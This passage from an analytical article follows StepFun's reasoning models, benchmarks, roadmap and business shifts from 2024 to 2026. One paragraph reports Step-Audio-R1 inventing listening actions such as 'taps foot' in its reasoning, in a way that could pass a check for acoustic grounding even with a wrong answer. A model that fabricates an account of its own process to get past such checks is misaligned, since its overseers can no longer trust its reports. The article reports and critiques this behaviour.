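| MMAU (speech, sounds and music) | 78.0% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| Wild Speech (conversation) | 51.1% | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| Average | 68.3% | 83.6% | 85.1% |

The average gain of 15.3 points is large, but more than half of it comes from Big Bench Audio, whose problems a person could solve from a written transcript. On MMAU, which includes music and everyday sounds, the new model did no better than the old one. Reasoning clearly helped with spoken problems, but there is much less evidence that it helped the model interpret the sound itself. The best evidence for that is the gain on MMSU.

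Tian and colleagues also tried removing the 0.2 reward for reasoning. The model's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500, and MMAU accuracy was 76.5% instead of 77.7%. They take this as proof that longer reasoning helps. The difference is only 1.2 points, though, and StepFun's own MMAU scores for this model differ by 0.7 points between two reports. Rewarding only correct answers also shortened the model's reasoning here, whereas the same kind of reward had made text answers longer in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

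The check for acoustic grounding can also fail, because the model can make up the acoustic features it mentions. In one sample, the model analyses a 28-second song. It writes that it is listening again, "taps foot", and settles on C# minor and about 72 beats per minute. The foot-tapping is made up, and the model has plainly learned how musicians write about listening. An answer written that way would pass a filter for musical terms even if the key was wrong.

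The supply of suitable problems also limited audio training. The team expanded the audio RL set to 200,000 examples without filtering for difficulty and got no improvement. When it trained on problems that the previous model always failed, rewards collapsed after about 50 rounds. Some of those problems may be impossible to answer from the sound, such as naming a car's make from its engine noise.

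StepFun described Step-Audio-R1 as the first successful audio reasoning model. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as success, since *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) lists an earlier system, R1-AQA, among the first to show that RL works for audio reasoning. The survey also notes that another project, Omni-R1, questioned how much the audio itself contributes in such tasks.

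In April 2026 StepFun replaced the model with Step-Audio-R1.5 and criticised its earlier method. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (Yuxin Zhang, Xiangyu Tony Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifiable rewards had turned audio models into "answering machines", accurate but terse and emotionally flat. A check on the final answer can't measure tone or whether a conversation flows. StepFun added RL from human feedback, with a reward model that compares each reply with a reference reply.

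The average over eight tests rose from 72.5% to 78.0%, second to Gemini 3 Pro's 79.7%. Most of the gain came from two tests. Scores rose from 24.6% to 41.2% on a test of long conversations, and from 64.4% to 82.8% on a StepFun test in which speakers ask about their own voices. The StepFun test has only 87 questions, so its gain is 16 more correct answers. Scores on spoken logic and mathematics hardly changed.

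This supports Zhu Jun's objection about rewards that are hard to define. In the same report, StepFun retested all the models under identical conditions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on Big Bench Audio, up from 92.1% in the November table, and moved ahead of Step-Audio-R1.

### STEP3-VL-10B and parallel reasoning

STEP3-VL-10B, from January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than Step 3. It went through 1,400 rounds of RL: 600 with verifiable rewards, 300 with human preferences and 500 to learn a method called parallel coordinated reasoning, or PaCoRe.

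*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Jiang also co-wrote, introduced the method for text. A model can only read a limited amount at once, and a single long chain of thought eventually fills that space. PaCoRe has the model make many separate attempts at a problem and keeps only the conclusion of each. The model then reads the problem and all the conclusions and writes a new answer. Sixteen attempts of 48,000 tokens add up to 768,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model has to read only sixteen short conclusions along with the problem to write the final answer. The process can run for more rounds.

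This method is much closer to exploring several paths, which Jiang attributed to o1 in 2024. It needs its own training because ordinary reasoning models, when working on programming problems, often ignored the conclusions they were given and started again. Hu and colleagues therefore trained on cases where most of the conclusions were wrong, so that choosing the most common one would usually fail. As training went on, the model got better at finding a correct answer even when every conclusion it had read was wrong.

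On HMMT 2025, a hard mathematics competition, PaCoRe's 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.9% with sixteen attempts. A majority vote among sixteen answers from the starting model scored 85.9%, and a vote among 256 did no better. Some of PaCoRe's advantage may come from the extra training rather than from merging the attempts. With more attempts and another round, it reached 94.5%, just above GPT-5's 93.2%, but used about 1.8 million tokens per problem, compared with GPT-5's 16,000.

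STEP3-VL-10B applies the same method to pictures, merging sixteen attempts. All of these scores date from January 2026:

| Test | One attempt | Sixteen merged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (text mathematics) | 78.18% | 92.14% | +13.96 |
| AIME 2025 (text mathematics) | 87.66% | 94.43% | +6.77 |
| All-Angles-Bench (several views of a scene) | 57.21% | 64.71% | +7.50 |
| SpatialViz-Bench (spatial puzzles) | 45.51% | 52.03% | +6.52 |
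| MATH-Vision | 70.81% | 75.95% | +5.14 |
| CountQA (counting) | 33.69% | 38.29% | +4.60 |
| MMMU | 78.11% | 80.11% | +2.00 |
| SimpleVQA | 53.08% | 54.64% | +1.56 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 64.91% | 64.54% | −0.37 |
| M3GIA (general cognitive tasks) | 78.33% | 73.50% | −4.83 |

These results are the best support for Jiang's claim. With one attempt, a model about a thirtieth the size of Step 3 beat it by 6 points on MATH-Vision, and merging sixteen attempts added another 5. Spatial tasks also improved a lot, but the largest gain was in text mathematics, and counting was still poor. The table doesn't include a vote among sixteen attempts for comparison, so readers can't tell how much the merging itself contributes for images.

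During RL, the model's answers to reasoning tasks such as science problems and puzzles got longer, as they had in text models, but its answers to perception tasks such as reading text or locating objects got shorter while accuracy rose. StepFun attributes the shorter answers to RL cutting out needless alternatives, so that the model settled on the right answer sooner.

StepFun also proposes a "missing trace" hypothesis to explain why longer reasoning did not emerge there. People glance at a scene, focus on a detail and correct themselves, but they almost never write this down, so pretraining text contains few examples of it and RL has little to reinforce. The hypothesis is plausible and fits the view that RL selects from what a model has already learned, but StepFun has not tested it directly.

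PaCoRe is supposed to make up for the missing traces by writing out several guesses and checking them against each other. StepFun's own example makes me doubt that this amounts to looking at the image again. When asked to locate a place in an image, the model reads earlier answers with horizontal positions of 220, 227 and 228, and considers choosing a value in the middle of the range. This is a form of averaging, which works well if the errors are random but still gives a wrong answer if all sixteen attempts misread the picture in the same way.

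StepFun next planned to train the results of parallel reasoning back into the model so that it could answer quickly, which the report calls compressing System 2 (slow thinking) into System 1 (fast thinking).

By May 2026 StepFun had a stronger model for images, Step 3.7 Flash, which lets users choose among three levels of reasoning. StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* reports a score of 95.3 on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, when the model can run Python code. LLM Reference's *V\* with Python* ranks that score second, behind Kimi K2.6's 96.9. STEP3-VL-10B had scored 84.3% with merged attempts and without running code. Code lets a model crop and enlarge part of an image and then look at it again, but the models and test conditions differ too much for these scores to show how much that helps.

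SimpleVQA is closest to Jiang's football example because it tests knowledge of facts about what a picture shows. Merging sixteen attempts added only 1.6 points to STEP3-VL-10B's score, while Step 3.7 Flash scored 79.2 with access to search. More thinking can help a model work out which stadium fits the clues, but it can't supply facts about the stadium that the model never learned.

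## How far the roadmap moved toward reasoning

When Jiang praised o1 on stage in September 2024, he also placed it in a longer plan. He said StepFun had always believed that the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has three stages: simulating the world, exploring it and summarising it. "Summarising" loosely translates the Chinese 归纳 (guina), which means working out general rules from particular cases. Jiang matched each stage to a recent product.

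Jiang's example of simulation was GPT-4o, which brought together the picture, video and sound abilities of OpenAI's earlier, separate models. He thought this mattered because the physical world is multimodal, so a combined model can imitate it better. His example of exploration was FSD v12, Tesla's driving software, in which a single network turns sensor signals directly into control commands. According to the Geopolitechs transcript, he expected other smart devices to use large models in a similar way.

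o1 represented the last stage, but with a qualification. In the Chinese transcript from 网易, Jiang calls System 2 ability the precondition (前提条件) for summarising the world, so o1 had not yet got there. He also called the three stages "directions" and said all of them had advanced a great deal within a few months. They were evidently not steps that had to be finished one at a time.

### Where reinforcement learning sat in the plan

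In May 2025 Jiang described the roadmap as a sequence of technical steps. Models would start with a single kind of data, then combine several kinds, then unify understanding and generation. Reinforcement learning would come next, followed by AI for science.

The two versions of the roadmap match if the first three steps correspond to simulation, RL to exploration and science to summarising. That pairing is an inference from the order. If it is right, o1's kind of training moved from the third stage to the second in eight months, and scientific discovery replaced it as the last stage.

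In a third account, given in July 2026, StepFun's technology chief Zhu Yibo said that the company's diagram from early 2024 already had RL as its second stage. This agrees with the May 2025 sequence but is hard to reconcile with what Jiang said on stage in September 2024. His example of exploration then was FSD v12, which learned largely by imitation, from video of human driving, and his example of the third stage was the model trained with RL. The two accounts could both be true, since the diagram may have been organized by training method, while Jiang was describing each stage's purpose.

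Zhu's recollection is plausible, but the evidence from early 2024 doesn't confirm it. According to 虎嗅, StepFun launched its first models in March 2024: a language model with 100 billion parameters, a multimodal model and a preview of a trillion-parameter model. The remarks 虎嗅 quotes from Jiang that month are about customers and don't mention RL. The roadmap it describes, which had not changed since StepFun's founding, doesn't include RL either. Zhu was also looking back after more than two years, by which time every large AI company used RL.

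| Date | Account | Order | Place of reasoning or RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Zhu Yibo, recalling it in July 2026 | Three stages | RL is the second stage |
| September 2024 | Jiang | Simulate, explore, summarise | System 2 is a precondition for the third stage |
| May 2025 | Jiang | Single modality, fusion, unification, RL, AI for science | RL is the fourth of five steps |
| Since 2023 | 虎嗅, writing in November 2026 | Single modality, multimodality, unification, world model | Not mentioned |

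### The February 2025 open day

The best case that reasoning became central starts with StepFun's first open day for developers, held in Shanghai on 21 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Jiang told Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, that agents needed multimodal ability and slow thinking before they could take off. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task with tools. Multimodal ability would let it perceive its surroundings, and slow thinking would let it plan, try things, reflect and correct its mistakes.

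A rough calculation shows why the second matters. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, it finishes about 61% of the time. The error and repair rates are invented, but the effect gets stronger as tasks get longer.

Jiang demonstrated a finance agent called Little God of Wealth (小财神), which read a news story, worked out which sectors and shares it might affect, and wrote a report. The agent used StepFun's newest reasoning model, according to 青山 (2025), in *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*. Jiang also said the company's models ranged from imitation learning to reinforcement learning.

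The rest of the day was less about reasoning. StepFun had just released two open models, Step-Video-T2V, which makes video from text, and Step-Audio, which handles spoken conversations. By then it had 11 multimodal models and one reasoning model, Step R-mini. Jiang set out five levels for agents on devices: simple tasks, combined tasks, complex tasks, tasks the agent starts by itself, and emotional companionship. Slow thinking obviously helps with complex tasks, but its benefit for companionship, which Jiang put at the top, is much less obvious.

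StepFun's next releases moved toward reasoning. It released Step-R1-V-Mini in April and Step 3 in July, and had an audio reasoning model by the end of the year.

### The second trend of May 2025

In May 2025 Jiang named reasoning as one of two trends in AI models. The other was unified understanding and generation, where one model both interprets and produces images or video. He thought this work had not yet reached the stage of GPT-1, the 2018 model that began OpenAI's GPT series.

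A GPT-style language model learns both to understand and to generate text by predicting the next token, and developers could improve both abilities by making the model larger. For images, companies generally used one kind of model for understanding and another for generation. Jiang's comparison implies that nobody had yet found a single method for images that would improve with scale as GPT had.

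According to Zhang's report for TMTPost, Jiang wanted a single model partly because it would make generated content meaningful and relevant to its context. He also considered unification crucial to a "world model", which predicts how a situation will change and which he saw as the way to both AGI and agents. For instance, a robot about to lift a cup needs to predict what the scene will look like afterwards, which is a kind of generation, and then recognise whether the cup has moved, which is understanding.

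StepFun also had a business reason. DeepSeek had given away a strong reasoning model, so reasoning alone no longer set a start-up apart. Jiang said StepFun was one of the few Chinese companies that covered every kind of data and insisted on models that were multimodal from the start.

The two trends also overlap. Jiang's idea of painting as a chain of thought depends on unification as much as on reasoning.

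This supports the second reading of the roadmap, in which reasoning was added to an older plan without replacing it. Jiang's sequence put unification before RL, but StepFun started building reasoning models before it had achieved unification, so the sequence is a poor guide to what the company's researchers were doing.

Staff changes also moved StepFun toward reasoning. In June 2025 Duan Nan, who had first led its work on video generation, left along with some core members of the video team, according to 虎嗅. The flagship models that followed were built for reasoning and agents. StepFun thus gave priority to reasoning in what it built next, while unification remained a more distant goal, and Jiang thought work on it had barely begun.

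### From reasoning to agents

By September 2025 Jiang was talking mainly about agents. In a Shanghai speech reported in TMTPOST's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents’ Future* (2025), he predicted that agents would work longer without help and move from the digital world into the physical one.

GMT8 Press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025) gives his third prediction, in English, as a move from "experiential learning" to self-evolution. "Experiential" here probably means learning from recorded human experience, because Jiang went on to say that human data is limited and biased and that a model relying on it alone cannot surpass people. Agents would instead learn from interacting with their environment.

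That is close to the exploration stage of his roadmap, now with a training method. It also goes beyond the RL in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, where nothing the model wrote changed the next problem. An agent using a phone changes the screen with every tap and has to respond to the result.

StepFun released two such systems in December 2025, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site. GELab-Zero has 4 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone. It operates apps through their ordinary screens. Step-GUI covers tasks in more than 200 apps and can divide its work between the device and the cloud.

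A search found no public statement by Jiang on the risks or oversight of reasoning models and agents, and no published safety commitment from StepFun.

### A new chairman and a phone

On 26 January 2026 StepFun announced Yin Qi as chairman, along with more than 5 billion yuan in new funding. Jiang continued to run research and daily operations. Yin had helped plan StepFun's strategy in 2023, and much of its algorithm team came from his own company, Megvii.

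虎嗅 describes the change as a shift from a "technical roadmap" to a "commercial loop". That fairly describes 2026, but the interest in devices was older. Jiang had made device agents the theme of the open day eleven months before Yin became chair. In May 2025 he argued that phones and AI glasses mattered because they collect information about the user's surroundings, which an agent needs in order to help.

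StepFun's early consumer apps had also disappointed. The company had hoped that users' conversations would improve its models, which would attract more users. But chats from Maopaoya (冒泡鸭), its role-playing app, did little for the models' general ability, and more chats did not make the models better at complex tasks. StepFun closed the app in September 2025.

Supplying phone makers went better. StepFun says its models were on more than 42 million phones by early 2026, from brands including OPPO and Honor. The drawback was that StepFun and the manufacturer had to agree on what the model could do and which apps it could use.

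Yin's answer was for StepFun to make its own. In July 2026 the company announced a phone, the STEPX Neo, with an operating system designed around agents, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes (鉅亨網). An agent phone priced at 3,999 yuan went on sale in October. TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026) describes an unconfirmed plan to move phones into a separate company and keep the models in the original one. StepFun may now find it harder to raise money. Reuters reported on 4 December that it had paused its plan to list in Hong Kong, after an anti-corruption investigation of Shanghai's party secretary led regulators to re-examine technology investments he had supported.

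Jiang's recent remarks are also about business. In March 2024 he said StepFun would focus on consumers and avoid the usual business of installing customised models on clients' own systems. In September 2026 he was promoting finance models as shared infrastructure, with engineers who turn a client's procedures into working software, according to 界面's *阶跃星辰姜大昕：金融垂类大模型正从单点应用走向金融AI基础设施共建* (2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile, though a shared finance model needn't be a custom one.

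### Step 3.5 Flash and Step 5

StepFun's models changed with the strategy. Step 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 196 billion parameters but uses 11 billion for each token, compared with 38 billion in Step 3. StepFun designed it for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task, so speed and cost matter as much as the quality of each answer.

Step 5 is larger, with about 600 billion parameters, of which it uses 27 billion per token. StepFun released a preview on 20 September 2026 and the finished model on 1 December. The preview accepts text and images and can take in a million tokens at once, according to *阶跃星辰发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (高, 2026). StepFun aims Step 5 at programming and professional work.

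Zhang Xiangyu, StepFun's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper that introduced the ResNet image-recognition network, said its designers wanted shorter chains of thought. The difficulty, he said, was to shorten them without losing reasoning ability. Zhang discussed the design with people at Tsinghua University, and StepFun released details of the conversation on 7 December, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻).

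StepFun's approach was a "narrow and deep" network. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, L, one after another. When it writes a chain of thought of T tokens, each new token can build on the earlier ones, so the longest possible run of successive steps is roughly

$$\text{steps} \approx L \times T$$

A network with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens has up to 600,000 successive steps. A network with 120 layers can reach that number in 5,000 tokens, so in principle it can do more of the reasoning internally and write less of it down. But doubling the depth without adding parameters means making each layer about 29% narrower, because the number of parameters in a standard network grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width.

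The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the finished Step 5 used 53% fewer output tokens per task than the preview and cost 36% less. The company also ranked Step 5 first for overall intelligence among the models it had tested that are known to have fewer than a trillion parameters.

Zhang Xiangyu attributed much of the improvement to good data in post-training, the training after the model has learned from general text, rather than to the architecture. There was no clear causal evidence that depth had saved tokens, and adding layers had not really solved multi-step reasoning.

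For the next model, he might consider a loop that passes a token through the same layers several times, which adds steps without adding parameters. Training would gradually increase the number of passes and supervise the intermediate results so that the network learned to use the extra depth.

Like StepFun, other AI companies wanted shorter answers. 钛媒体's *实测阶跃STEP-5*, a hands-on test from 2 December, describes AI companies at the end of 2026 as competing to make the least wordy model, after competing on size and benchmark scores a year earlier. Its title describes Step 5 as quick but prone to occasional slacking, which is a risk of training a model to think less.

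StepFun had also kept its older goal of modelling the physical world. Zhang Xiangyu described computer code as one way to represent that world, but he did not want to believe it was the final one, because people don't understand their surroundings by writing code. He expected that a more fundamental representation existed and would be easier to learn. In the same week, StepFun was advertising for robotics researchers to build an "embodied reasoning brain" that would break down household and factory tasks, practise them in simulation and recover from failures.
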